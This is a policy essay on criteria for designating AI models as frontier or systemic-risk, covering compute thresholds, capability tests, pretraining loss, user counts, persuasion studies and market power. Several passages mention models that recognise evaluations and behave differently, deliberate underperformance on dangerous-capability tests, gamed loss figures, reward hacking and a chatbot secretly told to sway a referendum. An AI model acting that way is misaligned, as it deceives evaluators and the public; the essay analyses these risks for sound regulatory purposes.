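Despite its criticisms, Epoch concluded in 2025 that compute can still pick out models that deserve a closer look, because the most capable models will probably continue to come from the biggest spenders. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) has since made even this modest use less secure. The post, published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, contains figures that companies normally keep secret. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares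 Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which let a company get more capability out of each operation.

### A threshold that can only go up

The disclosure is a problem for the FRONTIER Act because it puts the Claude models below 10^26 operations, where the bill's definition of a frontier model begins. The bill also counts reinforcement learning, but this would not raise the models above the threshold, because Anthropic's staff clarified that their figure already includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

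So most of the 2026 Claude models would not be frontier models under the bill. Anthropic might still be a frontier developer, because one training run above 10^26 is enough, and a commenter in the same discussion noted that the disclosure does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. But the safety framework the bill requires has to cover only the developer's frontier models. A competitor that matched Anthropic's efficiency and never trained a model above 10^26 would have no duties under the bill, however capable its models were.

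The bill by the US House of Representatives lets the responsible official, an under secretary of commerce, raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, which would be the obvious fix. An increase can take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published, and the bill requires a review every two years of whether one is warranted. It also requires the official to set the level that best covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account. That is odd, because better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 by the first review, and only a new act of Congress could lower the threshold to match.

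Upward-only revision has a precedent. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers, and measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, an exporter to a country such as China or Russia needed a licence above 2,000 for a military buyer and above 7,000 for a civilian one. As ordinary business computers got faster, presidents repeatedly raised the limit, which reached 190,000 by 2002. Based on this precedent, one would expect a technical threshold to become too strict over time.

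Raising the threshold did not fix the measure. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that the controls dealt with individual machines, while a buyer could link many uncontrolled ones to do the same work. In 2006 the government replaced the unit of measurement. Training compute is a less direct measure than computer speed, which was what the export rules were trying to control. It is only an ingredient of what AI laws are trying to control, and the amount a dangerous model needs can fall.

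The one-way rule also reasonably stops an agency from extending its own reach to hundreds of small developers without asking Congress. But a bill could prevent that and still let the agency lower the threshold, if it could do so only for companies above a certain level of spending. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10^26 line alone might miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects the lower line to burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible. The EU has already avoided the problem, since Article 51 lets the Commission amend its threshold in either direction as technology changes.

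### Testing the model itself

The direct way to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon is to test it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices carry out a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates. This approach identifies a dangerous model even if it was trained with little compute, and it avoids flagging a model that took a lot of compute to train but is mediocre at dangerous tasks.

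Such tests are slow and their results are noisy. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it, the success rate has tripled, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time. A regulator could ask for 200 volunteers instead of 40, but that would be expensive, and it would have to repeat the test for each important new model. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI research, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them.

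A low score is especially hard to interpret because of under-elicitation: the testers may not have found the right way to ask, or the model may have given refusals that a determined user could get past. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's earlier models, complained that the British government's testers seemed to have had only shallow access, while Anthropic kept its methods for getting around refusals internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Users have far more time than evaluators and can use techniques invented after the test, so a test result is a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A law that relies on tests should give testers a version without refusals, let them fine-tune it, and require them to test again when the developer adds important tools.

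Companies normally want high scores on capability tests, and the usual worry is that they train their models on the test questions. If a high score could lead to designation, a company might prefer a low one in hacking or biology, and could get it by testing carelessly or by training the model to do badly on anything that resembles the test. Scores may also be misleading because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, predicts that models will become increasingly aware of when someone is evaluating them.

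Tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2% by 2025. No model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal threshold of 85% set in 2023 would have singled out GPT-4 at first, but it would then have covered nearly every serious model released since, and their scores would have been too close to distinguish them.

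A partial answer is to put many tests on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a method of this kind, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b. The model's expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. Since every result says something about both θ and b, researchers can estimate a model's ability from whichever benchmarks it happens to have taken, and can add harder ones as the old ones saturate. Anthropic keeps its own version with internal tests. The index measures general ability, though, so a high value is a reason to test for biological or cyber capabilities and does not itself show that the model has them.

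### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something between an input and a test. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ ln p(token)

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 37% if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers normally do. GPT-4 had about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 and does not know what they will be.

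Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is another way to express loss. The proposal is meant to pace development, but a legal designation could use the same measure. The main advantage of loss is that it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. If a company got the predictive ability of a 10^26-operation model from 10^25 operations, the loss would show it immediately. Loss can also be measured before post-training starts, which would give a regulator some warning.

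The trouble is that loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show how much this matters. The Chinese site's other report on the disclosure, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
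| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the considerably more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Radar Digital cautions that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the index scores come from different test configurations. The different data do not affect the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3, since both losses come from OpenAI. Different test settings might explain part of the 12-point gap between those two models, though I would be surprised if they explained all of it.

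In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi similarly concluded from OpenAI's chart that nearly all of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and reasoning, because loss hardly changed in the almost three years between them. But according to Radar Digital, the evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the years before, while measures of capability showed no equivalent acceleration. Researchers disagree about the reason for this mismatch.

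OpenAI conceded most of this in advance. Its post lists several weaknesses: post-training is neglected, companies are hard to compare, there is no direct link to a task people care about, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Kaplan's example therefore refutes a rule that uses loss alone, which is simpler than the one Pachocki proposed.

Companies could also game the measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but it would be harder to say whether a company was cheating if it changed how it splits text into tokens or trained the model to predict several tokens at a time. Larsen and colleagues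 think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover abilities that the company had hidden.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit is in force, companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in large pretraining runs, so the first company to leave the agreement or steal the results could advance very quickly. They still favour the proposal as a start. Kaplan worries that companies held back in pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score by illegitimate means. He would rather combine capability indices with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the companies.

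### What each measure would have caught

Suppose Kestrel, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital and banking software, took 6 × 10^25 operations to train and gained its skill from reinforcement learning on security problems after a fairly ordinary pretraining run. The EU would presume that it has high-impact capabilities, but the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. Its loss would look unremarkable, and it might score only slightly above its competitors on a general index. A hacking test would quickly reveal its ability, if someone had a reason to run one.

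The lower compute threshold is useful here because it provides the reason for testing a model. It would also require testing perhaps a couple of hundred other models by 2028, most of which would be fine, so the first round of tests would have to be cheap and automated. Expensive trials with human novices would make sense only for models that scored highly in that round.

Now suppose Kestrel took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. No compute threshold in either jurisdiction would cover it, and the Commission could designate it only if someone noticed what it could do. The developer's own staff are the most likely to notice. A law could therefore require developers to report any model that passes a specified test of dangerous capability, whatever its training compute, and protect employees who report one when the company does not. The American category of covered frontier model is already based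 on a cyber benchmark, not compute. A reporting duty would still miss a developer that never ran the test. Small developers of specialised models, such as biological tools, are the least likely to have a team that runs it.

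## Measuring societal influence

The European Union has already designated one AI service based on its number of users, using a count the company supplied. Such a count is easy to collect. It is hard to dispute when a service is far above the threshold but much less reliable near it. It also does not show how strongly a model affects its users or whether they could manage without it.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

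The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI's figure covers only ChatGPT's search function. Search Engine Land reported that it was 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period. By September 2025 it was 120.4 million.

The designation threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. According to *DSA Recital 76*, a service used by a significant share of the population may pose disproportionate risks compared with smaller services. ChatGPT had passed the threshold by October 2025 at the latest, but the European Commission designated it only on 31 August 2026, when its declared figure was 159.1 million users. The delay was over whether a chatbot is a search engine. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under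 EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported in April that the Commission was still assessing the matter.

Article 3(j) of the law defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format". *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that a written answer is another format. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) adds that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, and that publishers can keep their pages out of its results with the same kind of tags they use for Google.

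Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it answers from memory, because training compressed much of the web into its weights. This seems a stretch, since the law counts people who see indexed information, and a model's weights contain no index of pages. Lorente and Gardhouse admit the wording is a potential problem but think relying on it would put form above substance.

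The main argument against the designation is that the law regulates intermediaries, which store or pass on what other people provide. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it is more like a publisher. Bassini and Palumbo describe this problem in *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) but still favour applying the law, because the AI Act's duties for models do not cover the interface. If a user starts talking about self-harm, for example, the interface may need to show a warning or end the conversation, even if the developer has trained the model well.

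The European Commission's published reasoning is very short. According to *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The alternative was to call it a platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Lorente and Gardhouse had argued that ChatGPT is partly a platform, since users can publish customised versions of it. But platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload, and Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content.

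The search label leaves it unclear how much of ChatGPT the strict duties cover. In Stan's example, a request to name the candidates in a local election should now be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped write the law, objected that some of the chatbot's risks fall outside the strictest duties, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač*. If designation is based on influence, the case for covering conversations is stronger, since a long conversation is probably more likely to change someone's mind than a list of names.

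The gap may turn out to be small. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the required risk assessment can be used to examine the whole product, including how OpenAI trains the model and how ChatGPT selects and cites sources. The Commission also announced that it would gain powers to investigate "any related system", though the extent of those powers won't be clear until it uses them.

### What the designation requires

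OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. The Commission gives the deadline as January 2027, and PPC Land (2026) as the end of December 2026. From then on, OpenAI must:

- assess each year how the service contributes to risks such as illegal content, harm to minors and users' mental health, and damage to elections and fundamental rights;
- reduce the risks it finds;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
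- publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows;
- give approved researchers access to data.

OpenAI must also do a new risk assessment before it adds any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that this could be especially demanding for an AI company because its models and features change so often. The designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but breaches can cost OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

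None of this takes ChatGPT off the market. The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* reports that OpenAI opened self-service advertising to buyers across Europe on the day of the designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives a later count of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

Scrutiny of this kind is slow and fairly expensive. The Commission designated Temu, an online marketplace, in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risk from illegal products. At that pace, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in 2028, several generations of models later. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi cite estimates that compliance costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. But the Commission can remove a designation that is no longer justified, as it did in May 2025 for Stripchat, a video site, after its user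 numbers fell.

### Counting the users of a model

Unlike ChatGPT's designation, which covers a service, the AI Act covers models, and two of its Annex XIII criteria measure use. Under the first, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

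The business threshold is low, since 10,000 is about one in 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million enterprises. It also counts a two-person design studio and a national hospital group as one user each. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers may not be counted, because it has no reason to register with anyone. These flaws matter less than they might, because passing 10,000 does not automatically designate a model. The Commission still has to decide, and the number of business users is one factor it considers.

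The law never defines "reach". Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a usable definition in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. Like Hacker and colleagues, they worry about bias in a widely used model, which might tend to produce arguments against AI regulation, for instance, or repeat a stereotype in its stories. They concede that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but think that its harms are almost certainly happening already, whereas researchers disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are.

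They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which means giving it an input and getting a response. Every organisation that offers the model to users would report three numbers each month:

1. registered users who sent the model more than N requests through an app or website;
2. for services that need no registration, the internet addresses that sent more than N requests;
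3. users who sent more than N requests through an API, the connection that lets one program call another.

A regulator would then add up the reports for each model. N should be higher than one, so that a single try does not count, but low enough to include casual users. Whoever offers the model would have to report, including a cloud company that hosts an open-weight model, and not only the developer. This improves on counting the developer's own customers.

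The proposal has two thresholds. The reporting threshold determines which organisations must submit figures. Röttger and colleagues expect it to be in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of organisations. The trigger threshold, probably in the millions, determines when a model's reach counts towards a designation. Nobody has the data to set either threshold well, so Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months first. The regulator could then choose a reporting threshold that captures, say, 90% of all use.

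The study rejects easier sources of data such as downloads, social media mentions and surveys. Downloads and mentions measure popularity and are easy to inflate, and surveys fail because most people do not know which version of a model they are using. But counting each version separately can understate a model's reach, a problem the study does not address. If a company with 60 million users splits them evenly between two versions, each version has a reach of 30 million. A legal criterion would have to add together versions that share most of their training.

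The duties that follow from designation may also be poorly suited to models designated for their influence. Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the code of practice, which explains the duties for models with systemic risk, concentrated on dangerous capabilities and treated discrimination and harm to democratic processes as optional. A developer designated for its model's reach might therefore have to guard the weights against theft, which does nothing about bias. Röttger and colleagues think the general duties, such as writing a report on risks, could also cover bias, but a designation based on influence should require that explicitly.

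### One person, three apps

Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that their method would sometimes count the same person twice, but call the likely effect negligible. That is true for the largest services. ChatGPT's true figure would be below 45 million only if OpenAI had counted each person more than three and a half times on average.

Near the threshold, double counting can determine whether a model qualifies. Suppose 30 million people use a model in its maker's app, 25 million use it in a partner's app and 5 million use it through other software. The model has 60 million users if nobody uses more than one of these, but only 30 million if everyone in the two smaller groups also uses the maker's app. With a threshold of 45 million, the model qualifies only if double counting adds no more than 15 million to the total.

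A survey could narrow the range. If it found that 40% of the partner's users also had the maker's app, that would remove 10 million repeats, and the total would be between 45 and 50 million, depending on the last 5 million people. If the overlap were 60%, the total would be between 40 and 45 million. The objection to surveys does not apply here, because people only need to know which apps they use, and the companies can say which model each app runs.

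Existing law addresses double counting loosely. According to Prighter's *Recital 77*, a service should count each person once "where possible". But Lewis Silkin, a law firm, explains that the duty neither requires nor permits companies to track people to avoid double counting. Google states that its EU counts overstate unique users, since someone with two accounts or two devices may appear several times. Tolerating some double counting to protect privacy is reasonable, but it makes a count of 46 million weak evidence that a service has 45 million users. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, declared 46.6 million.

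A designation rule could use both ends of the range. A model would qualify automatically if its largest single channel passed the threshold, because the true total is at least that large. If only the sum of the channels passed, the regulator would have to commission a survey before deciding.

The unit of designation matters even more than the overlap. The Digital Services Act counts each service's users separately. The maker's app has 30 million users and the partner's has 25 million, so neither would reach the 45 million threshold, even if the model behind both had 60 million separate users.

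### Influence per user

A count of monthly users gives the same weight to someone who asks for one recipe and someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every evening. It also doesn't measure how much those conversations change people's views.

The best evidence on how much AI can change political opinions comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and compared the results with control groups. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 41% more than reading a short message written by the same model. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on average,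 and by about 26 points if they had started out opposed. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation remained.

The differences between models matter most for designation. Special post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and a better prompt raised it by up to 27%. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by about 3.5 points, while ten times as much training compute would add an estimated 1.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Persuasive models worked mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more influential in an ordinary update, without gaining users or crossing a compute threshold.

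These numbers are higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers told the models to persuade and paid the participants, who might not otherwise have sat through a political argument. Opinions on an issue may also be easier to move than votes. In a separate experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. That is still a large effect for one conversation compared with political advertising.

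The experiments are a better guide to what a developer could do deliberately, because changing a model's instructions takes minutes. Suppose 10 million people discuss a referendum with a chatbot whose owner has secretly instructed it to favour one side. If their views shift towards that side by an average of 5 points and 40% of the shift lasts a month, they will still be 2 points closer to it on average. That could matter in a close referendum, although points on a scale of agreement do not translate directly into votes.

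A designation for influence could therefore start with user numbers and then require two tests. The first would check for slant in the model's answers to contested questions under its normal instructions, and the second would measure how persuasive it is when told to persuade. The developer should repeat both after major updates, and auditors should be able to see the public version's instructions.

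### Use inside other products

Many people encounter a model without knowing it. Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure, such as reading an article a model wrote or receiving a decision it helped make. They argue that including it would count nearly every internet user as exposed to every major model, which would make the measure useless.

The exclusion makes sense for casual exposure, but it also leaves out some of the most consequential uses. If 500 recruiters use a model to screen two million job applicants, its reach is counted as 500. Yet a bias in the model could affect all the applicants, who never type anything into it and are less able to notice the bias than someone chatting with the model directly.

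A narrower count would avoid the problem of infinite reach. Businesses that use a model to make or prepare decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending, insurance or medical care, could report how many people those decisions affect. The developer often cannot supply this number because it sees only requests from the business, which knows how many applications it has processed.

### Dependence

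Suppose a hundred million people chat with one model and could switch to a competitor in five minutes. Another model has 3,000 registered users, all in hospitals that would need four months to replace it. Any measure of reach would rank the first model far above the second, but losing the second tomorrow would do more damage.

Financial regulators already designate technology suppliers on this basis. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. It lets the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector. They consider four things:

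- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are;
- whether those firms use it for critical functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

User counts do not capture the last two. DORA also allows authorities to discover hidden use, because it requires every financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts, including important subcontractors. The authorities work from these registers, so they do not depend on a supplier to declare its own importance. A supplier can contest the proposed designation before it becomes final. Afterwards, a lead overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes, with daily penalties if the supplier does not cooperate.

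The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. The scheme still covers AI indirectly to some extent, because banks often use these models through the large cloud companies on the list. But overseeing the cloud company helps only partly if the fault is in the model, which it did not train and may be unable to fix.

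The United Kingdom has a similar status, the "critical third party". The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. In deciding, the Treasury considers how essential the supplier's services are and how many firms use them. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

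The registers that financial firms keep would transfer fairly well to hospitals, energy companies and public offices, but most of these keep nothing comparable. A government that wants to designate AI systems based on how much society depends on them should probably begin by requiring essential services to record which models they use, for which tasks, and how long replacing them would take. The services should also test the replacement time by switching to the substitute for a day, since an untested estimate is likely to be optimistic.

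## Measuring concentrated power and funding

A hospital that needs four months to replace its AI model is in a weak position to refuse a price increase. The supplier has market power, the ability to charge more or offer worse terms without losing many customers. Economists have measured market power for decades, and two designations in competition law depend on it. As of December 2026, neither covered a company whose main business is developing AI models.

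People also use "concentrated power" to mean control over something competitors need, such as advanced chips or data centres, or political and coercive power, which is the ability to sway elections, watch a population or command weapons. Regulators can count chips, but they have not agreed on how large a share is too large. Political and coercive power has no accepted measure, although people who worry about AI-enabled coups care about it most. Measures of market power would not show, for example, that a developer with 8% of commercial sales was the only supplier of a model to its country's army.

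### The concentration index

The usual measure of how concentrated a market is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), adds up the squares of the companies' market shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is a company's share in percent. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly would score 10,000 and a hundred equal companies would score 100.

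If the two smallest companies merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 and the index rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging companies' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. A merger of the two largest would add 2,400. The US merger guidelines of 2023 presumed that a merger was harmful if it raised the index by more than 100 and left it above 1,800, so even the smaller merger would have far exceeded both limits.

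The index measures concentration at one moment, but a score of 3,000 is much less worrying if the leading company changes every year than if the same company has led for ten years. The index also treats every company as independent, so it doesn't show that one cloud company owns part of two competing developers.

### Which market?

Calculating market shares requires first deciding which products compete with each other. Competition authorities usually ask whether customers would switch to other products if a single company controlled all the products in question and raised the price by 5 or 10%. If many would, the market has to include those other products too.

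This is hard to apply to "frontier models". Many users pay nothing, the price of a given capability keeps falling, and the best model for programming may be mediocre at reading medical scans. Each release also moves the frontier, so an unchanged model can fall out of the market.

The result can depend almost entirely on how the market is defined. Suppose the four companies above sell the best hosted models, which account for 60% of all AI use, and twenty makers of smaller and open-weight models have 2% each. In this wider market, the four companies have shares of 24, 18, 12 and 6%, and the index falls from 3,000 to 1,160. Whether they look dominant depends on whether a customer such as a bank would accept an open-weight model as a substitute. The unit used to measure market share matters too. A free model has almost no share of revenue, even if it is the main reason the other companies can't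 raise their prices.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the Digital Markets Act, notes that "AI" can mean a language model, a chatbot or a feature inside a search engine, and that it is important to specify which one raises the problem. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to make this choice for search. ABC Money's *CMA analyses feedback on proposed Google search user choice requirement* (2026) reports that the CMA found Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, including AI queries that draw on search results. The CMA's designation of Google covers the AI answers inside Google's search pages but leaves out Gemini, Google's separate assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review.

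### The EU's gatekeeper test

Under the Digital Markets Act, a company is a gatekeeper for a particular service if it has a significant impact on the EU market, the service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and its position is entrenched and durable. The law presumes all this if the company and the service pass these thresholds:

- EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one;
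- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of the last three financial years.

The presumption works much like the compute threshold in the AI Act, but companies have contested it more often. Of 15 attempts to rebut it, the European Commission accepted seven, rejected three and investigated the other five further. Google and Microsoft kept their email services from being designated this way, partly because email runs on open standards. The Commission can also designate a service that doesn't meet the thresholds if it carries out a market investigation first.

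In April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services. The law covers only the kinds of service it lists, which include search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models as such. A chatbot might qualify as a virtual assistant, but no company had reported one that met the thresholds. In June, Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* that large technology companies were giving EU officials user numbers for their assistants.

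Some respondents to the review complained that three years is too long for AI. Their complaint is supported by the published figures for ChatGPT's search function, which had far fewer than 45 million EU users in 2024. On those figures, the presumption could not apply before the end of 2027, more than a year after the Digital Services Act designation. The Commission declined to shorten the period. A long period makes sense because a company that leads for a single year may have no lasting power. But as a compromise, the law already lets the Commission impose only some of the duties on a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. The Commission has never used this option, which seems well suited to a fast-growing AI developer.

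The test has come closest to covering AI through cloud computing, which developers use to train and run their models. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) takes the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers even though neither meets the thresholds, partly because customers increasingly choose a cloud company for its AI tools and partnerships. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports that sources told Reuters a final decision was likely within weeks.

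Respondents to the review blamed the missed thresholds on how the law defines business users and end users. For example, a patient whose hospital keeps its records on Azure may not count as a user of Azure. A developer that sells its model mainly through other companies' software would benefit from the same ambiguity, so a gatekeeper test for AI would need a better way to count indirect use.

### Strategic market status in the UK

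Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) sets out the three parts of the UK's equivalent. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, hold a position of "strategic significance" in that activity, and have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

Strategic significance sounds like the phrase that a law on strategically important AI would use, but it has a commercial meaning. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a company has it if at least one of these is true:

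- it is very large in the activity;
- many other businesses use the activity in their own work;
- it could extend its power into other activities;
- it can largely determine how other businesses behave.

National security is not on the list. The company must also have market power, so the CMA could not designate a small laboratory with a uniquely dangerous model or a large developer that faces strong competition.

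The CMA designated Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms, in October 2025. A year later it proposed to designate Microsoft for business software, including its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft easily meets the turnover test, with worldwide revenue of about £247 billion. According to the CMA, more than a million organisations in the UK use Microsoft's business software. Legal 500 reports that the CMA was not persuaded that AI would weaken Microsoft's power within five years.

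That forecast is probably the weakest part of the case, because AI could make switching easier. If a coding agent can move a company's files, macros and databases to a competitor's software in a week, Microsoft's customers are less locked in than they appear. But an assistant that comes with the software they already have gives them another reason to stay. Microsoft disputes the findings and told Reuters that all its products, including Copilot, work alongside competing services, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The consultation on the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed, and a final decision is due by February 2027.

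Both regimes have therefore regulated AI mainly where it is part of an older product with a dominant position. A developer that becomes powerful by selling models faces little risk of regulation under either regime for the next year or so.

### Chips and data centres

According to TechRadar, Amazon has 30% of the European cloud market and Microsoft has 25%. These two shares add 1,525 points to the concentration index. If Google is third, the index can be at most 2,550, and its exact value depends on how Google and the other companies divide the remaining 45%. But cloud revenue includes payments for storage, databases and email. It doesn't show who has tens of thousands of suitable chips free in one place, which a developer needs to know before training a large model.

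Counting chips is more direct, but the result depends on which chips are counted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped by then. Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only in November. Counting approved chips would therefore have overstated Chinese developers' computing power, while counting only the chips they owned would have understated it by leaving out what they rented.

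A better criterion would be the share of a country's AI computing power that a company owns or has reserved by contract, with faster chips counting for more. Large data centres are hard to hide, and most contracts leave a record. None of the main regimes sets a threshold for this share, and it isn't clear what the threshold should be. A company with 25% of the computing power might be harmless if another 60% is available to rent at a fair price, but formidable if the rest is already reserved under long contracts.

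### Revenue and spending tiers

Funding is much easier to measure than power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, uses it to sort developers above its compute threshold into tiers. The thresholds over 36 months are $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of AI spending for "large" developers, and $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending for "very large" ones. Developers must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds for a tier, and are reassessed on the first day of every month.

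The bill counts spending on the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation of AI, whether the company records it as an expense or an investment, so a company can't lower its total by reclassifying costs. The list doesn't mention the cost of running a finished model for customers. A company that uses the same chips for training at night and for customers during the day would have to divide the cost between the two uses, with some freedom in how it did so.

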